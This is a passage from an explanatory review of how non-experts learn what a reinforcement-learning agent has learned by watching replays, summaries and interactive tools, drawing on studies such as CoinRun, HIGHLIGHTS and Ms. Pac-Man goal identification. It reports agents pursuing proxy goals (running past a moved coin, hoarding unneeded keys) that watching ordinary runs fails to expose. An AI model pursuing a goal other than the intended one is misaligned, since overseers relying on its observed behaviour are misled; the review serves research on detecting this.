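# How non-experts inspect and change an AI agent's learned behaviour, and what they conclude from it

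## What can be learned about an agent by watching it

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Such agents play video games, steer robots and operate web browsers. For most of them, nobody wrote the rule that determines which action to take in each situation. The agent learned it in training, by trial and error, from demonstrations or from people's feedback. The rule is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which even specialists find hard to interpret. The agent's makers know what they rewarded, but the agent may have learned something different.

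The simplest way to learn about an agent is to watch it work. People with no training in machine learning can do this, such as the operator of a warehouse robot or an official who has to approve a system. Many of the tools built for them build on watching by picking out clips, showing two agents side by side, letting the user set up the scene, or attaching an explanation. What these tools can add depends on how much people can already learn by watching alone, which is a lot about some things and almost nothing about others.

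This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, as set out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025). At each step the agent is in a state, described by a set of features. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that grades the immediate result. The learned rule for choosing actions is the policy, π. It either assigns each state s a single action, π(s) = a, or gives each possible action a probability in that state, π(a|s). Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time.

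A trial run is one episode of the agent acting, from a starting situation to an end. A replay is a recording of a trial run that a user can watch, pause and rewind. When training stops, people begin using the agent, often in situations its makers did not foresee, and the policy runs without the reward that shaped it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) introduced the example that most discussions of goal misgeneralization still use. The example is based on CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. A generator keeps producing new levels, so the agent cannot rely on a memorized route. In the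 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the run.

The trained agent reliably reached the coin at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings gets stuck or acts aimlessly. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going right led to the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. A goal that stands in for the intended one in this way is called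 a proxy goal.

"Goal" here means what the behaviour looks designed to achieve, and does not imply that the agent sees the coin and declines it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of a CoinRun agent and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain the problem. Both early papers also found that a little variety in the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In the replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

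### What one run is worth as evidence

A viewer who has seen the agent finish several ordinary levels might think there is a 90% chance that it seeks the coin and a 10% chance that it just runs right. How should further replays change those probabilities?

She can use Bayes' rule to update her odds between the two accounts, multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities of what she saw under each. Her odds are currently 9 to 1. In an ordinary level the coin is at the right-hand end, so a coin-seeker and a right-runner do the same thing with the same probability. The ratio is therefore 1, and her odds will still be 9 to 1 after fifty more such runs, though she will probably *feel* surer.

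Then she sees one run in which the coin has moved and the agent goes past it. Suppose a coin-seeker would do that with probability 0.05 (it slips, or an enemy blocks the way) and a right-runner with probability 0.9. Her new probability that the agent seeks the coin is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 / 0.135 = 1/3.

A single replay has taken her from 90% to 33%. A second one like it would take her below 3%.

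These figures are illustrative, and the 0.9 assumes a coin well off the right-runner's path. A coin placed at random is often on that path, so a viewer learns less from seeing the agent collect it. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59% of test levels, while a script that only moved or jumped rightwards at random collected it in 55.5%. Without that comparison, a viewer could take the agent for an inconsistent coin-seeker.

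If a coin-seeker collects a moved coin 95% of the time and a right-runner about 55%, a viewer who starts out 90% sure that the agent seeks the coin should be 94% sure after seeing it collect one, and 50% sure after seeing it miss. A miss is therefore much stronger evidence than a hit, and a viewer who happens to see a right-runner collect the coin on two levels will become more confident, wrongly, that it seeks coins. The calculation is rough because some of the script's misses must have been deaths.

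Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the difference between telling and untelling levels an exact form. Write R for the true goal, R̃ for the proxy goal, and V^R(π; θ) for the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that policy π can expect in level θ when R sets the reward. A level is non-distinguishing if

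argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

that is, if every policy that does best by the proxy also does best by the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best by the proxy falls short by the true goal, by more than a chosen margin C. The definition is about training: a non-distinguishing level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy well. It applies to spectators too, since an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in such a level also performs the real task perfectly before their eyes.

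Adding a few distinguishing levels to the training mix is sometimes enough to teach the agent the intended goal, as with the 2% of random coins. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is still nearly optimal by the usual standard of average reward, so ordinary training may settle on it. They ran experiments in three maze games, including one about a mouse whose cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the mouse game and one other, standard training produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of the mix. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

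If 1% of levels are distinguishing, someone who watches twenty randomly chosen training runs has an 82% chance of seeing no distinguishing run, and would have to watch 69 to have an even chance of seeing at least one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second program searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on those. This usually helped, but not always. A human inspector has the same reason to search for distinguishing runs rather than rely on a random sample.

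### Four conclusions a viewer may draw

A viewer who says she understands an agent may have drawn a conclusion about how competent it is, what goal it pursues, what caused one outcome, or how it will act in situations she hasn't seen. She can have excellent evidence for one of these conclusions and none for another.

An agent's competence is the easiest thing to judge by watching it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The viewers estimated what percentage of its task each robot had learned. Their estimates rose over time, following the robots' actual progress. They also noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first but the other robot later overtook it.

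Observers may attribute goals to an agent that its reward does not encode. In an earlier round of nine interviews about an agent crossing a frozen lake, one observer thought it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in the reward encoded safety. This evidence is thin, because nine people is a small sample and one interview question asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which invites talk of intentions. The larger study cannot settle the question either, because participants were told in their briefing what the reward was.

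Watching an agent can show that it is pursuing a goal, but not necessarily whether the goal is the right one. For simple runs on a grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a run came from a goal-directed policy rather than an arbitrary one. The probability was 0.9999 both for a run that reached the goal wherever it lay and for a run that went to where the goal used to be. It was low, at 0.07, only for the run of a policy that got stuck.

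The cause of a single outcome is even harder to identify by watching. If the CoinRun agent dies at a pit, it may be bad at jumping, an enemy may have thrown off its timing, or the level may be impossible to finish. A replay shows what happened, but not whether the agent would have survived without the enemy, which viewers need to know before they can say the enemy caused the death.

Knowing an agent's goal helps to predict what it will do in new situations, but is not always enough. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never met in training. For about 90% of the pairs held back as a check, a single score for each object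 was enough to predict which of the two the agent would reach more often.

But the order of preference depended on the whole training history. A preference for a feature from the first stage outlasted the second, and swapping the stages could change the outcome considerably. Replays of an agent doing its latest task don't show this. There is also no rule of thumb for which features an agent will prefer. Shape generally counted for more than colour in these mazes, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

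### How studies score the conclusions

To find out whether users are right, a study needs a question with a known answer. Each conclusion has its usual test.

| Conclusion | Example from CoinRun | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "It gets through most levels" | Choose the better of two agents |
| Goal | "It is after the coin" | Goal identification: pick the trained goal from a list |
| Cause of one outcome | "It died because an enemy threw off its jump" | Find a fault that the researchers planted |
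| New situations | "It will fetch the coin wherever it is" | Predict the agent's next action or actions |

None of the tests measures only what it is meant to measure. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir had participants watch clips of two agents playing the arcade game Frogger and say which performed better. Some participants seem to have judged an agent worse because it looked indecisive, though its style of play may not reflect its score.

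*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) points out that users' predictions of an agent's next action are easy to check and can be collected in almost any environment. But the next action can also be easy to guess, and one step shows little about a task that takes thousands. In CoinRun, for example, a user who always predicts that the agent will move right will do well whichever goal she believes it has. The test exposes a mistaken belief only in situations where that belief would lead her to predict the wrong action. To test whether users understand the causes of an agent's behaviour, Gyevnar and Towers suggest another method besides the planted fault, which is to ask what change to the situation would have made the agent act differently.

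In the cleanest study design, participants try to identify an agent's goal. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of the 100 participants saw explanations of an agent's decisions and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

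Users in this test choose from a list that includes the right answer, whereas someone watching an agent in ordinary life has to come up with one herself. The test also treats the reward the agent was trained on as the right answer, even if the agent learned to pursue something else. If the test were run on the CoinRun agent, "get the coin" would count as correct.

In many studies, researchers only ask users how well they understood the agent or how satisfied they were with the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that these ratings measure users' opinions, not whether the explanation serves its purpose. They would keep the ratings as a second measure, to check whether users who think they understand the agent also perform well. A user who rates her understanding highly but predicts the agent's behaviour badly is arguably worse off than one who knows she doesn't understand it.

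Only between a fifth and a quarter of the surveyed papers on explaining agents include a user study. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers and found user studies in 16, a count that Towers and colleagues cite. The 2022 preprint of that survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had found them in 12 of 49. A newer survey by Saulières, which has the same title, found them in 55 of 238.

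### Four assumptions behind "I watched it, so I know what it learned"

The viewer's inference is valid only if four separate conditions all hold.

(1) *The runs shown are typical of use.* Runs from CoinRun's training levels represent only levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. If the agent meets only such levels in use, the assumption holds, and the viewer's mistaken belief about its goal causes her no problems.

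People can tell what an agent has learned by watching its runs only if the runs would have looked different had it learned something else. Runs in levels where it would have acted the same either way don't help, however many or typical they are. In *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) drew on cognitive theories of how people form concepts from examples and concluded that teaching users about an agent could be much more effective, for instance by showing them counterexamples of alternative behaviours.

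(3) *The user has thought of what the agent really learned.* If an explanation never occurs to the viewer, it has, in effect, a probability of zero, and no replay can raise it. The viewer in the worked example considered two explanations. Langosco and colleagues considered a third, that the agent heads for the wall at the end of the level, which also predicts that it will run past the moved coin. To test this, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which ruled out "go to the wall" but was consistent with "go right".

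The same researchers found an odder learned goal in an agent trained to open chests with keys in a maze. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and the training mazes had more chests than keys. When there were more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. Few people watching the training runs would have listed collecting unneeded keys as something the agent might do.

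(4) *The user's confidence tracks accuracy.* Researchers call this calibration. A well-calibrated user is right about nine in ten of the things she is 90% sure of. Without calibration, neither she nor anyone who relies on her report can tell which of her conclusions are sound. Towers and colleagues found that participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often highly overconfident, and that their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they picked the right goal.

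## Choosing which moments of a replay to show

A simulated agent can play thousands of games in a day, too many for anyone to watch, and little of interest happens in most of them. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) proposed that software should pick out a few revealing moments. The result is a summary, a short set of clips from many trial runs that represents the agent's behaviour.

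What viewers learn about an agent from a summary depends on the rule that picked the clips. A useful summary deliberately shows untypical moments, because a representative sample of a self-driving car's day might be mostly waiting in traffic and would probably leave out the child who runs into the road. Viewers therefore can't assume that the clips show the agent's typical behaviour, and they need to know which moments the rule favours and which it can miss.

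Some rules pick moments when the agent's choice of action matters a great deal, while others pick clips from which a viewer could work out what the agent would do in other situations.

### Moments where a mistake would be costly

To find high-stakes moments, Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program of the same name that relies on the agent's own estimates. Many agents compute, for each action open to them, how much reward is likely to follow. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. HIGHLIGHTS defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action:

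I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost close by on the right. The agent's estimates are 12 for going left, 11 for going up and −40 for going right, so the importance is 12 − (−40) = 52. Later, in an empty part of the maze, its estimates for three moves are 90, 88 and 87. The agent is doing much better here, but its choice of move hardly matters, so the importance is only 3. HIGHLIGHTS would show the junction and skip the later moment.

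In the published experiments the program went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips. It works as follows:

1. At every step of every game, it computes I(s).
2. It keeps the state if the summary still has room, or if the state is more important than the least important one kept so far, which then drops out.
3. It saves 40 consecutive steps around the state, ten of them after it, because a single frame means little without context.
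4. It considers no new state for the next 50 steps, so that clips do not overlap.

The most important moments in a game are often alike, and a viewer may learn little more from five narrow escapes from ghosts than from one. Amir and Amir added a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary has room for two clips and holds an escape from a ghost, with importance 52, and a chance to eat a power pill, with importance 20. The program then finds another escape, with importance 50. The basic version would replace the power pill clip with it. The variant compares 50 with 52 and leaves the summary unchanged, so the viewer sees both kinds of moment.

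### Dangers the agent does not recognise

The ranking depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Suppose that going right at the junction is as dangerous as before, but the agent has not learned to recognise this kind of ghost and its estimates are 12, 11 and 10. The importance falls from 52 to 2, and the moment does not get into the summary. The viewer may still see Ms. Pac-Man die if it happens within ten steps of a moment that the agent did rate as important. Otherwise the program leaves out the clip that the viewer most needs.

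Amir and Amir point out this weakness but did not test it. Participants in their study clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to other clips only for the best-trained of three agents. This may be because the two weaker agents' estimates were less accurate, but it may also be because those agents had fewer skills to show.

The CoinRun agent from the last section, which ran past the coin when researchers moved it, would be a hard case for HIGHLIGHTS. Clips from ordinary levels cannot show what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else, and adding levels with a moved coin might not be enough. If the agent does not represent the coin, as Trinh and Nguyen's evidence suggests, its estimates probably ignore the coin too, so this formula would rate running past it as unimportant. The summary would probably be full of jumps over pits and enemies, which would impress viewers without helping them identify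 the agent's goal.

The formula has another flaw in tasks with many possible actions. Some terrible action, such as steering off a bridge, is nearly always available, so nearly every moment looks important even if the agent would never take that action.

One way to work around the agent's blind spots is to let people decide which situations matter. Amir and colleagues suggest asking many people to program their own strategies for the task, then looking for situations that these strategies treat differently. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance estimates of several agents. Either method might show a danger that one agent has overlooked, though not one that everyone has overlooked.

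A summary can also give a false idea of how often things happen. If one clip in five shows a crash, a viewer may conclude that the agent crashes often, even if it crashed only once in 50 games. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes cited a single event to justify their judgement of an agent, and recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### What viewers learned from the clips

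Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants recruited online passed a quiz on the rules, then watched summaries of two agents side by side, without seeing the scores, and chose the agent they would like to play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of picking five clips. One took the first five stretches of play, roughly what a viewer sees if she watches from the start until she runs out of time. The other picked stretches at random. Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

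The opening clips misled participants comparing the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games, the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and participants often described it as reckless. People who judge agents by watching the start of a run, as most people presumably do, can therefore rank two agents wrongly even when one scores 70% more than the other.

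Random clips were harder to beat. In this experiment HIGHLIGHTS did clearly better than random clips only for the pair of medium difficulty, but a second experiment with 48 people found an advantage for all three pairs. The second experiment also tested the diversity variant. For the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, this variant raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold over the basic version. Participants often explained their choice for this pair by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. The two versions did about equally well for the two easier pairs.

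In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more accurate answers than random clips for one pair, but participants were no more confident in those answers. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they are unaware of what it left out. If so, better clips alone would not make viewers' confidence match their accuracy.

These experiments measured how people judged the agents' competence. All three agents had learned from the same reward, so participants did not have to work out what each one was trying to do. Amir and Amir suggested that when people are choosing between two agents, it might be better to show moments where the agents would act differently. The comparison tools in the next section do this. Other researchers have combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with heat maps of what the agent responds to, or compared HIGHLIGHTS with ASQ-IT, a tool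 that lets users request the clips they want.

### Other signs that a moment is worth showing

Huang, Bhatia, Abbeel and Dragan, in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), looked for critical states, in which it is very important to take a particular action. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, mention entropy as one way of picking such states. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

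H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s).

A state counts as critical when the entropy of the policy's action choice is low. With three actions, the entropy is 0.16 bits if the policy takes one action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and 1.58 bits if it takes all three equally often. This measure makes most sense for agents whose training rewards them for varying their actions wherever doing so doesn't hurt performance. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has zero entropy in every state, so entropy can't be used to pick out its critical states.

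Entropy and importance can rate the same moment differently. At the junction with the ghost, going left and going up are almost equally good. A policy that picks each half the time has a fairly high entropy of 1 bit, although the state's importance is 52. Choosing moments by low entropy finds those with one right action, while the importance formula also finds those with one very wrong action. Both measures depend on what the agent has learned, so both can miss a danger that the agent fails to recognise.

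Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) use a wider range of criteria, which they call interestingness elements. Their software searches the agent's history for moments including situations it met often or rarely, situations in which it was certain or uncertain what to do, and high and low points in its estimates of future reward. In their user study, people needed several kinds of clips to understand an agent's strengths and limitations. Rare and uncertain moments are useful in a summary because an agent may handle them badly without having rated them as important.

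### Clips that rule out rival accounts

High-stakes moments are not always the most informative. If every sensible agent would dodge the ghost, a clip of the agent dodging it tells the viewer nothing about which sensible agent she is watching. The alternative is to start from the viewer. The software assumes some model M of how she generalizes from clips, and searches for the summary from which that model would reconstruct the agent's policy most accurately. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as choosing a set T of k examples, each a state and the agent's action in it, to maximise

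ρ(π̂(T, M), π),

where π̂(T, M) is the policy the modelled viewer would infer from the clips, π is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar they are.

A common choice for M is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. A viewer who reasons this way infers the agent's goal from what it did, then predicts its next move by working out how to reach that goal.

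Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery robot. The robot loses reward for each action and three times as much for each patch of mud it crosses. The viewer knows that both reduce the reward, but not by how much.

In the first clip, the robot takes two extra actions to go around a patch of mud. A viewer who thought mud was harmless would have expected it to go straight on. The detour only makes sense if the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions, so the clip rules out every reward with a smaller mud penalty. In the second clip, the detour would take four extra actions and the robot drives through the mud, which rules out every reward with a mud penalty larger than that for four actions. After both clips, the viewer knows that the mud penalty is equivalent to between two and four actions, and its true value is three.

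Each clip supplies an inequality of the same form. If w stands for the weights of the reward, and μ for how much of each feature (mud, actions and so on) a path collects, then

w · (μ_shown − μ_rival) ≥ 0,

because the path the robot took must earn at least as much as the path the viewer might have expected. For the first clip, the path shown has two more actions and one less patch of mud than its rival, so 2w_action − w_mud ≥ 0. With w_action = −1, that gives w_mud ≤ −2.

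How much a viewer learns from the second clip depends on what she concluded from the first. If she learned only that mud is bad, she will probably expect a long detour and be surprised. A viewer who has already guessed the right penalty for mud will see what she expected and learn nothing. The same was true of the coin example in the last section.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, participants received a list of everything that could affect the reward, and the robot behaved optimally for a reward that the researchers had written. The clips helped participants find the weight of each item on the list, but they could not have revealed an unintended goal that was missing from it, such as the CoinRun agent's goal of going right.

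### When the software is wrong about the viewer

Viewers may predict what an agent will do by finding the most similar situation in the clips and assuming it will act the same way again, without reasoning about its rewards or goal. Researchers call this imitation learning. A summary designed for these viewers will cover many different situations, while one for viewers who infer rewards can be much more selective, because a few well-chosen paths may be enough to identify the reward.

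Lage and colleagues first tested in simulation what happens if the software assumes the wrong kind of viewer. One of their tasks was a grid of coloured squares, each colour worth a different reward. With the summaries they later showed to people, a simulated viewer that inferred rewards predicted 91% of the agent's remaining actions from clips designed for it, and 20% from clips designed for a viewer that copied the agent. The copying viewer predicted 63% from its own clips and 24% from those designed for the first viewer. Guessing would give about 20%, so the wrong assumption could make a summary almost useless, at least to a program that always makes predictions the same way. In some other simulated cases, the mismatch did little harm.

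They then gave 147 people recruited online one of the two kinds of summary. Some saw the coloured grid, and others saw an agent choosing treatments for simulated HIV patients, with the disease and drugs disguised so that medical knowledge would not help. After three practice questions, everyone predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

In the medical task, 78% of participants described some form of copying when asked how they had decided, such as looking for the patient whose blood tests looked most similar. Only one described working out what the treatments were for. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time after seeing clips designed for copiers, and 33% of the time after seeing clips designed for people who infer rewards. Guessing would have given 25%.

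On the grid, the type of summary made no difference. People got 38% right with one type and 37% with the other. They used a mixture of methods, and many described theirs too vaguely to classify. The 20 who described inferring a reward got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. But people chose their own methods, so those who inferred rewards may have been better at the task anyway.

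Human viewers also had ideas that neither model included. The instructions for the grid said that the agent responded only to the colours of the squares, yet some participants thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. Someone who believes this will draw different lessons from a clip than the software was designed to teach. People were less accurate overall than the simulated viewers with matching clips, but on the grid they did much better than the simulations when given clips designed for someone else.

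### Checking what the viewer has understood

Software that cannot predict how someone will interpret a clip can ask them. A fixed sequence of clips continues whether or not the viewer has understood. In earlier work by Lee and colleagues, carefully selected clips improved people's predictions about ideas taught late in the sequence but worsened their predictions about ideas taught early, perhaps because the sequence had moved on too quickly.

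Their 2024 study added tests in which the viewer, after a few related clips, draws the path she thinks the robot will take in a new situation. If she gets it wrong, the program shows her the right path, then an extra clip aimed at the mistake, and then further tests until she gets one right. The program also keeps a large set of beliefs she might hold about the reward, shifts weight between them after each clip and answer, and uses them to choose the next example.

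Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed the results of 204, in three equal groups. One group saw a fixed set of clips, another also took tests and saw the right answers, and the third received the full method. The typical total number of clips and tests was the same for each group. Everyone learned about two robots, the delivery robot and one with a harder task, in which it could be worth fetching a skateboard to ride to the goal. The study showed the mud and the skateboard as abstract shapes to discourage guesses based on common sense.

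The researchers scored predictions by regret, the difference in reward between the robot's path and the path the participant predicted. Average regret was 0.42 with fixed clips and 0.24 with the full treatment, a fall of 43%. The group that got tests and answers but no extra teaching averaged 0.29, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups.

*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), a thesis that reports the same experiment, also reports a second study with 204 participants. That study compared the whole treatment with only telling people the reward weights, in numbers and a bar chart, and with doing both. The table gives the average regret for all five conditions, where lower is better.

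| What participants received | Delivery | Skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clips | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Clips, tests and answers | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Clips, tests, answers and extra teaching | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| All of that plus the reward weights | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Reward weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |

Most of the benefit of testing came from the skateboard task. In the delivery task, a single action corresponds to about 0.21 on this scale, so people who saw fixed clips were off by about one wasted move per prediction, and the full treatment reduced that error by a quarter of a move. When Lee scored each prediction as right or wrong instead, the groups did not differ significantly, so the teaching seems to have made people's mistakes smaller but not reliably less frequent.

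People who received only the reward weights did worst, particularly with the skateboard, where working out the best path from the numbers takes several steps of planning. But they rated their way of learning as easier to use than the other groups rated theirs. They had seen no clips before the test, so the comparison shows that a correct statement of the goal was not enough to predict behaviour, though it may still help. Lee notes that Sanneman and Shah found the opposite in two other tasks, where telling people the weights worked better than showing them HIGHLIGHTS clips.

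Good predictions did not guarantee a correct idea of the goal. At the end of the first experiment, Lee asked participants to guess the reward weights, and checked only whether they knew which features raised the robot's reward and which lowered it. The group that received the full treatment had taken a course designed to teach them the reward, and made the best predictions in the experiment, but only 40 of 68 people got this right for the delivery robot and 37 of 68 for the skateboard. Lee takes this as a sign that they were not really reasoning by inverse reinforcement learning, although the software was designed on the assumption that they were.

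Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot were not much of a guide to their progress, since the ratings did not differ between the three groups. In an earlier study in the thesis, participants gave the lowest ratings for informativeness to the clips that the software scored as most informative. A clip that contradicts what someone believes can feel confusing even when she could learn the most from it.

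### Summaries for one person

Tests can also show what a viewer believes before the teaching starts. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) presents a system that first asks a viewer to predict what a robot will do in a few situations. It uses her answers to estimate which of 24 to 32 candidate policies she has in mind, then picks the clips that should move her most towards the robot's actual policy. It also allows for the chance that she misunderstands a clip, based on how many questions she has answered correctly.

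In a test with 30 students, 15 received personal summaries and the other 15 saw the same clips as everyone else in their group. All the students first learned how a robot behaved. The experimenters then told them that a software update might have changed its behaviour, and the students had to learn the new policy. This situation is realistic, and it is difficult because people have to give up a belief that used to be correct.

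Afterwards, the students ranked possible objectives in the robot's order of priority and removed any it did not have. Students with personal summaries averaged 86% for a robot looking for a charging station and 88% for a rescue robot, compared with 71% and 77% for the other students. The paper calls the improvement significant but reports no statistical test, and with 15 people per group the size of the effect is uncertain.

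This ranking task is closer to identifying goals than predicting the next move is. The students still worked from a list, though they could add their own objectives.

The system's guesses about people's beliefs were rough. In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues gave 33 people a written description of what each robot was trying to do, then asked them 12 questions about its actions. On average, people got nine right for the rescue robot and six for the charging robot. From their answers, the system identified the policy they had read about for 12 people in the rescue task and two in the charging task. It chose an almost identical policy for another seven people in the rescue task and 12 in the charging task. Some of the errors may have come from participants who misread or ignored the description and so never held the intended belief.

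### Letting the viewer choose some of the clips

Viewers may know best what confuses them. Qian and Unhelkar (2022) developed AI Teacher in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*. The system offers clips chosen by an algorithm, but also lets users set up a situation and see what the robot would do in it. It also gives short quizzes. Qian and Unhelkar withheld the answers to keep the comparison with other methods fair, but users could check their own answers by setting up the situation themselves.

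In the experiment, 24 people learned about three simulated robots: one for rescue work, one that navigated a room and one that sorted recycling. They could see up to 25 examples for each. For one robot they saw only examples chosen by an algorithm, for another they chose all the examples themselves, and for the third they could use both methods. They then answered 20 questions about what the robot would do next and ranked its objectives.

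People who could mix the two kinds of example scored higher than people who saw only the algorithm's choices, for all three robots. The gap was largest for the recycling robot (90% versus 68%). But each of those figures comes from only eight people, and across the whole experiment the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on the ranking of objectives (p = 0.22). Participants' ratings of their learning experience did differ between teaching methods, and most participants wanted both kinds of example.

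People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who combined their own with an algorithm's. If a larger study found the same, it would weaken the case for using algorithms to pick clips. But these robots were simple enough for users to think of situations that revealed the robots' behaviour, and users may not manage this with an agent that has learned something strange.

Many participants found the navigation robot hardest to understand, even though its task had only 400 possible states and the recycling robot's had about 80,000. The navigation robot sometimes drove backwards, which they had not expected. The number of clips a summary needs may therefore depend less on the size of the task than on how much the agent's behaviour differs from what people expect.

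*Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024) describes a later experiment that used the same system to explain how a real robot sorted blocks by size and colour. All 24 participants could request examples on a screen, and one group could also request them from the robot itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this would help people predict how the robot would handle situations outside its training, such as unfamiliar objects, two blocks in one place or different lighting.

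In ordinary situations, the two groups got 97% and 100% right. In unexpected ones, people who had worked with the real robot got 81% right and those who had only used a screen got 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The real-robot group had also spent about four times as long learning, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the robot alone. Qian and Unhelkar think the screen-only group may have guessed correctly that the robot would ignore objects it did not know.

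One participant offered the real robot green markers and a green pack of gum in place of green blocks, to see whether it would pick them up. Another put a shoe on the table. No algorithm that chose clips from the simulation could have shown these situations, because the simulation contained only blocks.

### Showing what the agent would not do

In all these studies, the clips show what the agent does. Booth suggested that people might learn more if they also saw counterexamples showing other possible behaviours. Narayan tested a similar idea in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), a thesis that appeared online in 2026. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong solution tend to remember the method better.

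Narayan used the delivery and skateboard robots and a fixed set of clips and tests. To find convincing mistakes, she chose the most common misconception for each test from the wrong answers in Lee and colleagues' study. One group saw a robot follow a path based on that misconception, explained what was wrong with it and then drew the right path. A second group drew the path and explained their reasoning without seeing a mistake first. A third group only drew the path.

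Of the 39 participants, 30 came back for another test a day or so later. The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. Wrong examples did not lead to better predictions on the same day or the next, and people did not rate them as more helpful. In the second test, the people who had only drawn paths got slightly fewer answers right than before, while the other two groups improved slightly. The thesis presents this as a sign of better memory for the policy, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), and only 8 to 12 people from each group came back. The experiment was too small to show that wrong examples don't work, but it offers little support for using them.

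Of the 25 people who had to explain their predictions in writing, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and they tended to predict better than the others. Only two mostly copied earlier examples, whereas most people in Lage and colleagues' medical task did so. Before choosing clips for a new task, a designer would do well to ask a few users to explain their predictions, to find out which kind of summary suits the task.

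## Showing two agents or two choices side by side

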